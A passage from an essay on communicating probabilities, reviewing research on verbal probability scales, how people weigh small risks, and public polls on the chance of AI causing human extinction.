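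Budescu, Por and colleagues repeated the test with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. They collected almost 11,000 valid responses, and people in every sample read the statements as closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended (Budescu, 2016, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*). Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the news site SciDev.Net that only 27 percent of those who saw words with a separate table understood the intended meaning, compared with 40 percent of those who saw the numerical range in the sentence. Budescu told them that respondents may have let their own opinions about the events influence their answers. People who already have a view about AI could easily do the same.

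In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues tested whether the IPCC had simply chosen the wrong ranges. They built a new scale from the way Americans in the multi-country survey ordinarily used the phrases, with "very unlikely" covering 0 to 15 percent and "unlikely" covering 15 to about 40 or 45 percent. Most British and Australian readers' estimates still fell outside the new ranges, but about 40 percent matched them, a clear improvement on about 25 percent for the IPCC's.

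Professionals disagree too. Ho and colleagues asked military intelligence analysts in Canada which probabilities best fitted the phrase "remote chance", and their answers averaged 28 percent. The average among British analysts was 17 percent. The US National Intelligence Council uses "remote" for 1 to 5 percent.

### Numbers alone or numbers with words

The IPCC studies compared words with words plus numbers, and Budescu recommended using both. But neither study had a group that saw only numbers, so they could not show whether the words contributed anything.

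Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, added that group. They asked 1,202 adults in the United States and Canada to imagine a crisis involving 1,000 displaced civilians. Participants saw the NATO scale, then an intelligence analyst's forecast about whether half the civilians would survive or, in another version, whether half would die. The analyst gave a word ("likely" or "unlikely"), the matching range (60 to 90 percent or 10 to 40 percent), or both. Participants then estimated the probability the analyst had in mind.

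With words alone, about 40 percent of the participants who had seen the full scale gave an estimate inside the correct range. With numbers alone, 69 percent did, and adding words to the numbers made no difference. The median estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" were both close to 50 percent, even though these participants had just read the definitions. Nearly a quarter of those who got only words answered exactly 50, compared with 3 percent of those who got only numbers. Some who answered 50 may have meant that they had no idea.

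The test was easier for people who saw numbers, because they could pick a number from the range on the screen. Still, repeating a forecast correctly at least shows that a person received it, and 3 in 10 people failed to do so.

### Direction and severity

Two phrases can express the same probability but draw attention to opposite outcomes. "There is a small chance that AI will kill everyone" makes people think about how it could happen, and a speaker could naturally add "because nobody knows how to control it". That reason sounds wrong after "It is unlikely that AI will kill everyone", which makes people think about why it might not happen. The psychologists Karl Teigen and Wibecke Brun called this property of a phrase its directionality.

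Mandel and Irwin warn that a phrase's direction can serve as hidden advice. Saying there is "a small chance" of disaster suggests taking precautions, while calling the disaster "unlikely" suggests that people can ignore it. Kent had pointed out in a footnote that a 30 percent chance of something important deserves attention, but an analyst who follows the scale and calls it "improbable" will sound much more negative than intended. All the phrases in the lower part of the IPCC and NATO scales have this negative direction, so anyone who used them to describe a low probability of extinction would sound reassuring, even without meaning to.

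Readers also attach different numbers to the same word depending on the event. American weather forecasters are a good test, because their official guidelines restrict "chance" to a 30 to 50 percent probability of rain. Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox (1986) gave professional forecasters medical statements that used the word. On average, the forecasters read "chance" as 39 percent when it described a twisted ankle being sprained rather than broken, and as 18 percent when it described a flu shot having life-threatening effects. They adjusted the word's meaning to how common they thought the event was, despite years of using the official definition.

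Severity may have an effect of its own, but the evidence is mixed. Budescu and Wallsten describe medical experiments by Weber and Hilton in which people attached higher probabilities to a phrase when the outcome was worse. Another team found that people attached lower probabilities to some phrases when the outcome was worse, and cancer patients gave similar readings whether the side effect of a blood transfusion was illness or death. Serious illnesses are usually rarer than mild ones, which makes the effects of severity and rarity hard to separate. Human extinction is as severe as an outcome can be, which might raise the probability people attach to a phrase, but it has never happened, which might lower it. People's beliefs about how common an event is affect their reading of "possible" and "likely" more than their reading of "improbable", so listeners who find the idea of extinction absurd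 could disagree especially widely with others about what "a real possibility" means.

### A 5 percent chance of extinction

Suppose a speaker thinks there is a 5 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. None of these experiments covered AI or human extinction, and Mandel and Irwin used only forecasts with probabilities of 10 percent or more, so applying the findings to this case is an extrapolation.

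The official phrase would be "almost certainly not" on Kent's scale, "very unlikely" on the IPCC's and "highly unlikely" on NATO's. Listeners would gather that the speaker doesn't expect extinction, but they could have in mind probabilities from practically zero to a third or more. The median of 33 percent from the Illinois study shouldn't be taken as a prediction, because its readers' opinions about the climate may have raised their answers. "A small chance" would be about as vague but would sound more like a warning.

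Most listeners who hear "a 5 percent chance" would probably think of a figure near 5 percent. The phrase would still be somewhat vague because, as Mandel and Irwin point out, a bare number can mean exactly, roughly, at least or at most that much. Its direction is also less obvious than that of "unlikely", although a speaker can easily make it clear by saying "only 5 percent" or "as much as 5 percent".

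The same probability expressed as odds is 19 to 1 against. This is as exact as the percentage and should have the same advantage over words, but none of these studies compared the two. Listeners would have to know that 19 to 1 against means 1 chance in 20, and the word "against" brings back the negative direction.

A combined form such as "very unlikely (about 5 percent)" should be much clearer than "very unlikely" alone, but probably no clearer than "5 percent". Adding a word can even make a number less clear. Mandel and Irwin describe a study by Knapp and colleagues in which people overestimated the risk of a side effect from cancer treatment far more when they read that it was "common" and affected "up to 1 in 10" than when they read only the number. A speaker who still wants to include a word could choose it for its direction and say "a small chance, about 5 percent".

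Copying the official range, as in "very unlikely (less than 10 percent)", would be worse. The range defines the phrase, but listeners could easily think it describes how uncertain the speaker is about extinction.

### How much precision to claim

Someone who says "5 percent" may be unable to justify choosing 5 over 2 or 15. Budescu and Wallsten argue that a statement can be no more precise than the uncertainty it represents, and words make it easy to respect this limit. Words also allow experts who disagree to sign the same report, which is part of the reason the IPCC chose them. But words can also hide how much the experts disagree. In 1951, the board's members could all accept "serious possibility" because the phrase did not reveal that their estimates ran from 20 to 80 percent.

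Vagueness also protects the speaker. If a forecaster calls extinction "a real possibility", almost no outcome could show that the forecast was wrong. Kent complained that analysts looked for expressions that seemed to have a definite meaning but absolved them of responsibility.

Numbers can also be imprecise, and a range makes the imprecision explicit. A speaker who says "somewhere between 1 and 20 percent" shows listeners roughly where the estimate lies and how unsure the speaker is, whereas one who says "unlikely" leaves them to guess both. Readers notice the width of a range. When Budescu and colleagues printed narrower ranges beside the IPCC's phrases, people's own ranges became narrower too. Speakers who want to avoid claiming too much precision therefore have a better reason to use a range than a word.

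A numerical probability is less informative when the event is vague. Budescu and Wallsten give the example of a forecaster who announces a 70 percent chance that it will be "warm" at noon, which they call meaningless because nobody has said what counts as warm. Amodei's 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" has the same problem, and replacing the number with a range would not fix it.

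Words are still the honest choice for people who cannot give even a range, such as Wolfe, the OpenAI employee who said he didn't know his probability of extinction. Under Kent's rule, they would call extinction "possible", with no adjective. Most people take that word to cover an enormous span of probabilities, which is what these speakers mean.

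## How people understand small chances of disaster

People who can correctly repeat "a 1 percent chance" may still have little idea how much to worry. Some treat a small chance as zero, while others give it far more weight than it warrants. *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards* (McClelland, Schulze and Coursey, 1993) found both reactions in an experiment with real money. Participants bid for insurance against a $4 loss, at probabilities from 1 to 90 percent. The average bid was close to the expected value (the loss multiplied by its probability) except at 1 percent, where some people bid nothing and others bid much more than the insurance was worth. A similar split appeared with a $40 loss, and the paper reports that it lasted through 50 rounds.

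Averages hide this kind of split. If half an audience treats a 1 percent chance of extinction as zero and the other half treats it as 8 percent, the average is 4 percent, even though no one in the audience treats it as 4 percent.

### Treating a small chance as zero

People often ignore small chances when they decide whether to buy insurance or take precautions. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) quotes an official estimate that only about 17 percent of the residents worst hit by Hurricane Harvey in 2017 had flood insurance. In the laboratory studies reported in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977), people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against rare large ones. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) describes a study in which people heard that the chance of dying in a car accident was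 1 in 4 million per trip, and 90 percent said they would not wear a seat belt.

One explanation is that people stop thinking about an event once its probability falls below a threshold of concern. This isn't always foolish, because finding out how likely a rare event is takes effort. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004) argue in *Neglecting Disaster* that this effort can put people off buying insurance even at a good price.

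Stating the same risk over a longer period can lift it over the threshold. *High Stakes Decision Making* (Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues, 2001) reports that people were more willing to wear seat belts when told they had a one in three chance of a serious accident over 50 years of driving. Similarly, a 1 percent chance of a flood each year is a 26 percent chance of at least one flood over a 30-year mortgage. In six experiments with real stakes, Chaudhry and colleagues found that giving the chance over a longer period led more people to pay for protection. The effect persisted as participants made repeated decisions and saw the results, though very long periods made people less sensitive to the size of the probability.

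An extinction estimate of 0.1 percent is therefore much easier to dismiss than one of 10 or 50 percent. An estimate of 1 percent might divide an audience, as a 1 percent risk divided the people bidding for insurance. Many listeners would probably ignore a steady risk of about 10 percent a century if a speaker described it as 0.1 percent a year.

This is an extrapolation from flood insurance, which has a price and pays the buyer after a flood. Nobody can insure against extinction, so a listener can only worry about it or support somebody who promises to prevent it. Refusing flood insurance also doesn't prove that a person thinks the chance of a flood is zero, since the price may be too high.

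People may be less likely to dismiss a small risk when its probability is uncertain. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* describes an insurance experiment with large sums of money and very small probabilities, some exact and some ambiguous. Many people paid nothing for insurance in either case, but fewer did so when the probability was ambiguous, and those who did pay then paid more. Every probability of extinction is ambiguous, so a speaker who admits this may not make listeners less worried.

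### Giving a small chance extra weight

When people choose between gambles with stated probabilities, they typically act as if small chances were larger than they are. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, measured this by asking 25 graduate students to compare gambles with sums of money they would gain or lose for certain. The median student considered a 10 percent chance of losing $200 as bad as losing $23 for certain, although the expected loss was only $20.

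Tversky and Kahneman explained such choices with decision weights. In their theory, people multiply the value of an outcome by its weight, where a textbook calculation would multiply it by its probability. For losses, the weight w of a probability p is

w(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

The exponent 0.69 is the median estimate for the students. An exponent of 1 would make every weight equal its probability. For a 1 percent chance, 0.01^0.69 is about 0.042 and 0.99^0.69 is about 0.993. Their sum is 1.035, which raised to the power of 1/0.69 is about 1.051. Dividing 0.042 by 1.051 gives a weight of 0.04, or 4 percent.

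| Stated chance of a loss | Decision weight | Weight divided by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 8 |
| 1% | 4% | 4 |
| 10% | 17% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 45% | 0.9 |

When the chance of a loss rises from 1 to 10 percent, the loss becomes ten times as likely, but people give it only about four times as much weight. They give a 50 percent chance slightly less weight than they should.

The top two rows are the least reliable. Tversky and Kahneman found that the formula fitted well between 5 and 95 percent, but they warned that people can either greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them altogether. In their data, the amount of overweighting at 1 percent varied with the size of the loss. The median student valued a 1 percent chance of losing $200 at $3, which is 1.5 times its expected value, but valued the same chance of losing $400 at $14, which is 3.5 times.

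A decision weight does not measure belief. The students knew the chance was 10 percent because the computer displayed it. Likewise, a person who hears that extinction has a 10 percent chance does not come to believe the chance is 17 percent.

People also hold mistaken beliefs about rare dangers. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked people how often various causes of death occur, and found that they overestimated the rare ones and underestimated the common ones. The researchers could identify these errors because they knew the real frequencies. Researchers have no such figure for extinction by AI, so they cannot say that someone who answers "20 percent" has overestimated the risk.

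If the weights applied to extinction, someone who heard "10 percent" would, when making a decision, give that chance 17 percent of the weight they would give certain extinction. But there are good reasons to doubt that the weights apply so neatly. Tversky and Kahneman expected people to be cautious about small chances of loss only if the outcomes were not extreme, and extinction is extreme. *Exaggerated Risk* also casts doubt on whether weights measured with money gambles carry over to decisions about precautions.

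### Telling small chances apart

People may also fail to distinguish one small chance from another. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) told people that the chance of a serious accident at a chemical plant was 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. Each person saw only one of these figures. According to Sunstein, people were on average willing to pay about the same for insurance in all three cases. The result was much the same for chances of 1 in 650, 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 68,000.

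Most people have no feeling for whether 1 in 100,000 is a lot, so they presumably just think "small". Psychologists say such a number has low evaluability, meaning it is hard to judge in isolation. Three researchers concluded that people need fairly detailed comparisons with other risks, such as car accidents, before they can judge differences between low probabilities. Seeing two numbers together may not be enough. In another study that Cass Sunstein cites, people would pay only 20 percent more to reduce their risk of serious injury by three times as much.

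The finding applies most directly to the lowest estimates of extinction risk. A 0.1 percent chance, or 1 in 1,000, and LeCun's 0.01 percent are both within the range the researchers tested, so people might react to them similarly even though one is ten times as large. People can probably tell 10 percent from 50 percent more easily, because they know what a coin toss is like. It is less clear how well they understand 1 percent, which is above the range in the chemical plant study but still small enough to confuse people bidding for insurance.

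Switching from a percentage to a count can make a small chance more vivid. LitCharts' study guide to Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* gives the example of a vaccine with a 0.001 percent risk of permanent disability. That risk sounds tiny, but a reader told that one of 100,000 children will be disabled pictures that child and forgets the other 99,999. Kahneman calls this denominator neglect. In a closely related mistake, ratio bias, people prefer 8 winning marbles out of 100 to 1 out of 10 because 8 is more than 1, although the chance of winning is lower.

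Describing a 10 percent chance of extinction as 10 futures out of 100 might therefore make listeners focus on the 10 bad futures and forget the other 90. "One future in 1,000" might also sound more alarming than "0.1 percent". The effect could be weaker than with the vaccine, because a possible future is much harder to picture than a disabled child. Surveys that ask for odds of extinction raise a related problem, because people have to choose the second number themselves.

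### When fear crowds out the number

Sunstein calls it "probability neglect" when people focus on how bad an outcome is and give too little weight to how likely it is. He thinks the tendency is strongest when emotions are intense. His main evidence is an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid a chance of either a $20 penalty or a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The median payment to avoid the penalty rose from $1 at a 1 percent chance to $18 at 99 percent, while the median payment to avoid the shock rose only from $7 to $10.

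Fear may not explain the whole difference. People know what a $20 penalty costs, so they can easily work out a reasonable amount to pay to avoid a 99 percent chance of it. A shock has no obvious price, and people who are guessing may give similar answers whatever the probability.

Sunstein's own experiment avoided this problem by describing one danger in two ways. He asked 83 law students how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either 1 in a million or 1 in 100,000, and some students read a gruesome description of the cancer. Students who did not read the description would pay an average of $71 to eliminate the smaller risk and $194 to eliminate the larger one. For those who did, the averages were $133 and $241, a proportionally smaller increase. But the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant, so the experiment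 did not confirm that vivid descriptions make people less sensitive to probability.

Other evidence points the opposite way. In the experiments reported in *Information Use Differences in Hot and Cold Risk Processing*, people who played a more emotional version of a card game paid more attention to the probability of losing than people who played a calmer version. This remained true when the researchers delayed the feedback, so the constantly changing odds could not explain the difference.

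Probability may also affect people's decisions without affecting how much they worry. In one study that Sunstein describes, people changed how much they would pay for risky investments when the probabilities changed, but reported almost the same amount of worry. If people respond to AI similarly, a researcher who asked only about worry would miss the effect of probability on which policies they accept. For example, someone might feel as anxious about a 1 percent chance of extinction as about a 10 percent chance, yet accept much stricter laws to prevent the larger one.

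Blame could also affect how threatening a risk feels. Peter Sandman and colleagues compared reactions to nuclear waste, which tends to make people angry, with reactions to radon, a natural gas that doesn't. Even when the risk was identical, people felt considerably more threatened by the waste. Outrage had about as large an effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. Companies are building AI on purpose, so a 1 percent chance that it kills everyone might alarm people more than a 1 percent chance that an asteroid does.

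If extinction frightened people as the shock did, a 0.1 percent chance would worry them a good deal, and a 10 or 50 percent chance would not worry them much more. But a shock or a painful cancer is personal and easy to imagine, while extinction can seem abstract, so much would depend on how a speaker described it. Sunstein also cites studies in which people became more concerned about an unlikely danger after discussing it, even when most of what they heard was reassuring. Telling an audience that the chance of extinction is "only 0.1 percent" may therefore worry them more.

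### Learning from experience

The extra weight people give to small chances seems to depend on how they learn about them. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students in Israel a set of gambles. Half the students read the probabilities. The rest had to discover them by clicking on two buttons, each of which produced a random result. They could click as often as they liked before choosing one button to play for money.

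In one problem, the students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10 percent chance of losing 32. Of those who read the probabilities, 64 percent chose the certain loss, compared with only 28 percent of those who learned by clicking buttons. The second group's samples were too small to show the danger clearly. They typically tried each button about seven times, and seven tries have a 48 percent chance of missing a 10 percent event. That chance rises to 93 percent for a 1 percent event and more than 99 percent for a 0.1 percent event.

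Fox and Hadar objected in 2006 that the cause might be sampling error rather than psychology. On their account, the students had seen too few rare events, rather than giving them too little weight. Barron and Ursino (2013) take up this objection in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* and look for causes beyond sampling error.

For extinction, the dispute hardly matters because no living person has experienced it. Even if the chance were 50 percent, experience would suggest zero. People learn of a 10 percent chance from a description, which should lead them to give it extra weight, but hundreds of millions of them also use AI regularly and have never seen it kill anyone. Hertwig and colleagues use a similar contrast to explain why parents and doctors may disagree about vaccines. A parent reads that 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after the vaccine, while the doctor has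 vaccinated many children and has probably never seen it happen. Each year without a catastrophe could similarly weaken the effect of a warning about AI, although such years are weak evidence against a 10 percent chance.

### Numeracy

Numeracy, the ability to understand and work with numbers, should affect how people respond to small chances, but the evidence is limited. Sunstein's law students responded more to a change in probability than the people judging the chemical plant did. That may be because they were more comfortable with numbers, but the two groups also answered different questions. Tversky and Kahneman's participants were graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who are probably more numerate than the public, and they still gave small chances too much weight.

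A few people who misunderstand a probability can distort the average for a whole group. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* examines the finding that people consider an outcome less likely when they learn the separate ways it could happen and the probability of each. In six experiments, a small proportion of participants who gave very low answers accounted for at least part of the effect. Some participants had not realized what the total probability was, and the effect shrank when the researchers helped participants understand the information.

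Speakers often explain the danger from AI by listing separate ways it could cause a catastrophe. Suppose a speaker gives a 4 percent chance that everyone dies from an AI-designed virus, 3 percent that AI starts a war that kills everyone, and 3 percent that AI kills everyone after seizing power, with no future counted twice. The total is 10 percent, but some listeners might think it is 3 or 4 percent. The experiments did not cover extinction, but stating the total as well as the parts would add only a few words.

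## What the public answers when asked for the odds

When researchers have asked members of the public how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100, the median answer has ranged from 1 in 30 million to 15 percent. Most of this gap comes from how the question was asked. One group gave a median of 2 percent when asked one way and 1 in 30 million when asked another.

### Percentages against odds

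The organizers of the 2022 forecasting tournament put some of its questions to 912 college graduates to compare its participants with ordinary people. They recruited the graduates through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The graduates came largely from the UK and the US, according to a post co-written by Bridget Williams. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median of 5 percent for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2 percent for extinction from AI. The AI figure lies between those of the tournament's superforecasters (0.38 percent) and experts (3 percent), whose forecasts Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) later published in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*.

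The organizers then asked the same people a different question, after first showing them ten events with known probabilities. For example, a fair coin lands on tails 1 time in 2, lightning kills 1 person in 300,000 over a lifetime, and a random newborn has a 1 in 10 million chance of becoming US president. Respondents then filled in the X in "1-in-X" for each kind of extinction. The median was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI. These medians were lower than the earlier ones of 5 percent (1 in 20) and 2 percent (1 in 50) by factors of 750,000 and 600,000.

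Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, offered an explanation in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He said people who give a low number often don't know the difference between 2 percent and 1 in 300,000. His example was Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission. He said she told the New York Times that she had to be an optimist about AI and extinction, and then put the chance at about 15 percent. Someone who uses percentages mainly for elections and exam marks may say 15 percent just to mean "low".

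The experiment can't show how much of the drop came from switching to odds, because the examples were introduced at the same time. Some respondents may also have taken being asked a second time as a hint that their first answers were too high. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader thought odds would lower the answers even with hardly any examples, because people mostly see odds used for very unlikely things, such as winning the lottery. Another expected the examples to matter more, and proposed showing one group rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003 percent for death by lightning, and another group common events as odds, such as 1 in 6 for a die landing on 5. The tiny answers should appear in the first group if the examples cause them, and in the second if the odds do.

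The institute has some evidence that the examples affect people's answers. In follow-up work, it removed the rarest events from the list, and Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that several people then chose the lowest number left. They seem to have used the list as a ranking and meant that extinction from AI was as unlikely as anything on it, so a recorded answer of "1 in 10 million" would reflect the numbers on the questionnaire rather than their own estimate of the probability.

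The second answers are not necessarily better, even though people gave them after seeing what small probabilities look like. A list of rare events can make answers too low, just as a percentage scale can make them too high, and 1 in 15 million is suspiciously low. Mammal species typically last about a million years, which implies a roughly 1 in 13,000 chance of dying out over the period in the survey, without counting nuclear weapons or AI. Humans are far more numerous and widespread than most mammals, so their natural risk may be well below that, but it would have to be more than a thousand times lower to match the survey.

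### Two American polls in 2023

Rethink Priorities, a research organization, polled American adults about extinction from AI in April 2023 and again in June. It drew both samples from Prolific and adjusted the results to represent the adult population. The April poll, of 2,444 people, used a verbal scale that started at "not at all likely". An estimated 9 percent of Americans thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22 percent thought it was within 50 years. In June, Rethink Priorities reported that 66 percent had chosen "not at all likely" in the April poll.

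The June poll asked 2,407 people for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The mean was 26 percent, the median was 15 percent, and the most common answer was about 1 percent. An estimated 13 percent of the population would have answered exactly zero. A journalist could therefore report, without misquoting the poll, that Americans put the chance at 26 percent or that their most common answer was about 1 percent. The researchers recommended showing the spread of answers.

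Two-thirds of the public called extinction "not at all likely", which seems hard to reconcile with a median estimate of 15 percent two months later. The switch from words to percentages probably explains part of the difference, but the deadline also changed. If the risk were the same every year, a 15 percent chance by 2100 would mean about 2 percent over 10 years and 10 percent over 50. Someone could reasonably call 2 percent "not at all likely", but that description would be hard to justify for 10 percent. The June report gives the 66 percent figure without a deadline, so it is unclear which comparison applies. The polls also used separate samples, and a well-publicized statement about extinction from AI came out between them.

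A YouGov poll from about the same time as the April survey did not give a deadline for extinction from AI. According to Rethink Priorities, 17 percent of Americans in that poll thought extinction "very likely" and 27 percent "somewhat likely". The total of 44 percent is twice the share in the April survey who thought it at least moderately likely within 50 years. Without a deadline, some of YouGov's respondents may have been thinking of the very distant future. The labels also differed, and "somewhat likely" may be easier to choose than "moderately likely".

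People might also have given low answers because they were afraid of seeming unhinged. To check this, the April poll asked respondents what share of other Americans thought extinction within 10 years was at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13 percent, while 9 percent of respondents said they thought so themselves. Embarrassment would produce a gap in this direction, but the gap is small, and people may just be bad at guessing what others think.

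In June the respondents also read the statement itself, which AI researchers and executives had signed. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like reducing the risks from pandemics and nuclear war. An estimated 59 percent of Americans agreed and 26 percent disagreed. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent can agree with the statement, because a 1 percent chance of everyone dying is a large risk, so the result doesn't show that 59 percent expected extinction or even thought it fairly likely. In the same poll, 68 percent said they worried about AI only a little or not at all in daily life.

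### Text boxes, sliders and "fifty-fifty"

How people enter a percentage also affects their answer. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll of about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main round. Participants typed in a box, moved a slider or clicked a button for a range such as 5 to 25 percent to estimate how likely very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, is to make humanity "go extinct or be substantially disempowered". For the three methods combined, the mean answer was 24 percent and the median was 11 percent.

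People who had buttons gave substantially lower answers. Nathan Young, who helped run the poll, suggested that buttons for "less than 1 percent" and "1 to 5 percent" made low answers seem more acceptable. Someone filling in an empty box could think of any of a hundred whole numbers besides 1 percent, and may not think of 0.1 percent at all. The buttons may also help explain why the median was below the 15 percent in Rethink Priorities' June poll, even though a higher median would be expected from a question that assumed advanced AI, included disempowerment and had no deadline.

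Another problem with an empty box is that people write "50" when they mean that they don't know. *Measuring Subjective Probabilities* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2018) reviews the evidence. People thinking aloud in interviews often said "fifty-fifty" to express uncertainty, and people who answer 50 percent are especially likely to explain that they have no idea or that nobody can know. The habit is more common among people who struggle with numbers.

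Bruine de Bruin and Carman tested two ways to reduce answers of 50 percent among 5,366 adults in the Netherlands. They asked about the chances of dying within 10 years, catching flu and other health problems. A third of the participants typed a number, a third clicked on a line running from 0 to 100 percent, and the rest clicked on a similar line and could then refine their answer on a magnified section. Fewer people answered 50 with either line than when typing, and fewer answered 0 or 100. These effects were largest among the less numerate. Answers on the lines matched people's health and behaviour at least as well as typed ones, so the people who moved away from 50 were not clicking at random.

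Nobody has a comparable check for extinction, but a few such answers could distort a poll badly. Suppose 80 of 100 respondents think the chance of extinction is 5 percent, and the other 20 have no idea and write 50. The mean is 14 percent, which is not close to what any of them believes. The median is still 5, which is a good reason to prefer it, but it would be 50 if more than half the respondents wrote 50. A "don't know" option would more simply keep these people out of the figures.

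After giving a first answer, participants in the AI Impacts poll read one of eleven short arguments and answered again. In the main round, 65 percent kept their answer, 20 percent raised it and 15 percent lowered it, for an average rise of about 1.3 percentage points. In an earlier round, which listed counterarguments below each argument, three times as many people lowered their answers as raised them. People who answered with a slider were the most likely both to raise and to lower their answers, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice.

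The argument that experts give human extinction a substantial probability, for example 5 percent, was the least effective at raising people's estimates. A reader suggested that people had first stated a higher number than they really believed and then moved towards the experts' figure. This is plausible because half the initial estimates were above 11 percent. If so, citing the experts' 5 percent to alarm an audience may reassure people who had guessed 15 percent.

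The evidence for that is thin, though. The 500 participants were divided among eleven arguments, which leaves about 45 people for each. Participants found a dummy argument, claiming only that AI might contribute a great deal to making music, more compelling than most of the real ones. One person rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26 percent to zero. Either many participants weren't reading carefully, or the numbers they gave had little to do with what they thought.

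### Four polls in September 2026

Days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, the London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico, between 13 and 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 percent said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate. *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, gives the other answers as 15 percent for a small risk and 7 percent for none, which leaves 15 percent who didn't answer.

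CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) appeared on 18 September, and the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 30 September. That month, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compared current concern about AI ending humanity with YouGov's 2023 figures. Each of the four questions described a different outcome, and none asked for a probability.

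| Poll | What people rated | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | Risk | Advanced AI "could destroy humanity" | 63% at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Concern | Future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very, 35% somewhat concerned |
| YouGov | Concern | AI causing the end of humanity | 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives concerned |
| CBS News | Worry | AI models "will act on their own to harm people" | Most worried |

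The Quinnipiac wording is the easiest to agree with of the three that mention humanity. Something that "could potentially threaten" survival need not be likely to end it, so a person who gives extinction a 0.1 percent chance could truthfully say they are somewhat concerned. For the CBS question, even an AI model that injured one person would count.

"Concerned" is also ambiguous. Rethink Priorities pointed out in 2023 that YouGov's respondents might be reporting how probable they thought the end of humanity was, how bad it would be, or how anxious they felt. Someone who thinks extinction has a 1 percent chance but loses sleep over it might answer "very concerned", while someone who thinks it has a 30 percent chance but feels that nothing can be done might answer "not very". The April 2023 poll avoided this by asking about worry and likelihood separately.

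The Politico scale comes closer to a probability but mixes likelihood with severity. "Almost certain" describes how likely something is, whereas a "significant risk" can be an unlikely event with terrible consequences. A person who believed Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" might reasonably choose significant, moderate or small. The 17 percent who chose "almost certain" might expect AI to destroy humanity, or they might only be almost certain that it *could*. The 2026 national poll that came closest to asking about likelihood is reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). In that poll, 27 percent of registered voters called extinction from AI likely, but only 6 percent put AI among their top two issues.

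Some headlines about the Politico poll reported ratings of risk as fear, including Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) and Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). But the 63 percent had rated a risk, and 26 of those 63 percentage points came from people who called it moderate. People can consider a risk moderate without being terrified of it, as many do with heart disease in their family.

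### Questions that don't mention AI

All these questions introduce the idea of AI ending humanity before asking respondents what they think of it. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tracks public awareness of the danger, tries to avoid this by asking people to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. It then counts how many people name AI. "Robots" and "computers" count as AI, but "technology" does not.

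In December 2022, 7 percent named AI. The share rose to 12 percent in April 2023, 15 percent in April 2024, 24 percent in December 2025 and 34 percent in a survey after the summer of 2026. Each survey had about 300 American participants from Prolific, so the last 10-point jump is larger than chance alone would normally produce. The Observatory admits that the method is rough and that some people don't take the questions seriously, and it puts little weight on the 34 percent alone. But if careless answers are about equally common in each survey, they can't explain the rise.

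This measures whether people think of AI when they think of extinction, not how likely they think AI is to cause it. A person could list AI third, after nuclear war and an asteroid, and still give it one chance in a million. The increase also doesn't show how the two-thirds who left AI out rate its risk. Some of them would presumably call it moderate if a pollster asked.

### Whether the public has an estimate

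Most people probably don't have a probability of extinction in mind before somebody asks for one. They have a vague sense that extinction is unlikely, or likely, or not worth thinking about, and they turn this into a number using any cues in the question. If they had a settled figure, ten examples of rare events should not have reduced it 600,000-fold.

The numbers also look strange beside answers about smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that in May and June 2026 a panel of the general public gave a median 35 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The 2023 median for extinction by 2100 was 15 percent. Taken literally, these figures make extinction nearly half as likely as an event that could be as small as a bad train crash. The later deadline and the difference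 between the two groups could explain some of this, but more likely both groups were roughly translating words into numbers. A general panic about AI is not a good explanation either, because the panel's experts gave the smaller event a much higher chance than the public did, at 62 percent.

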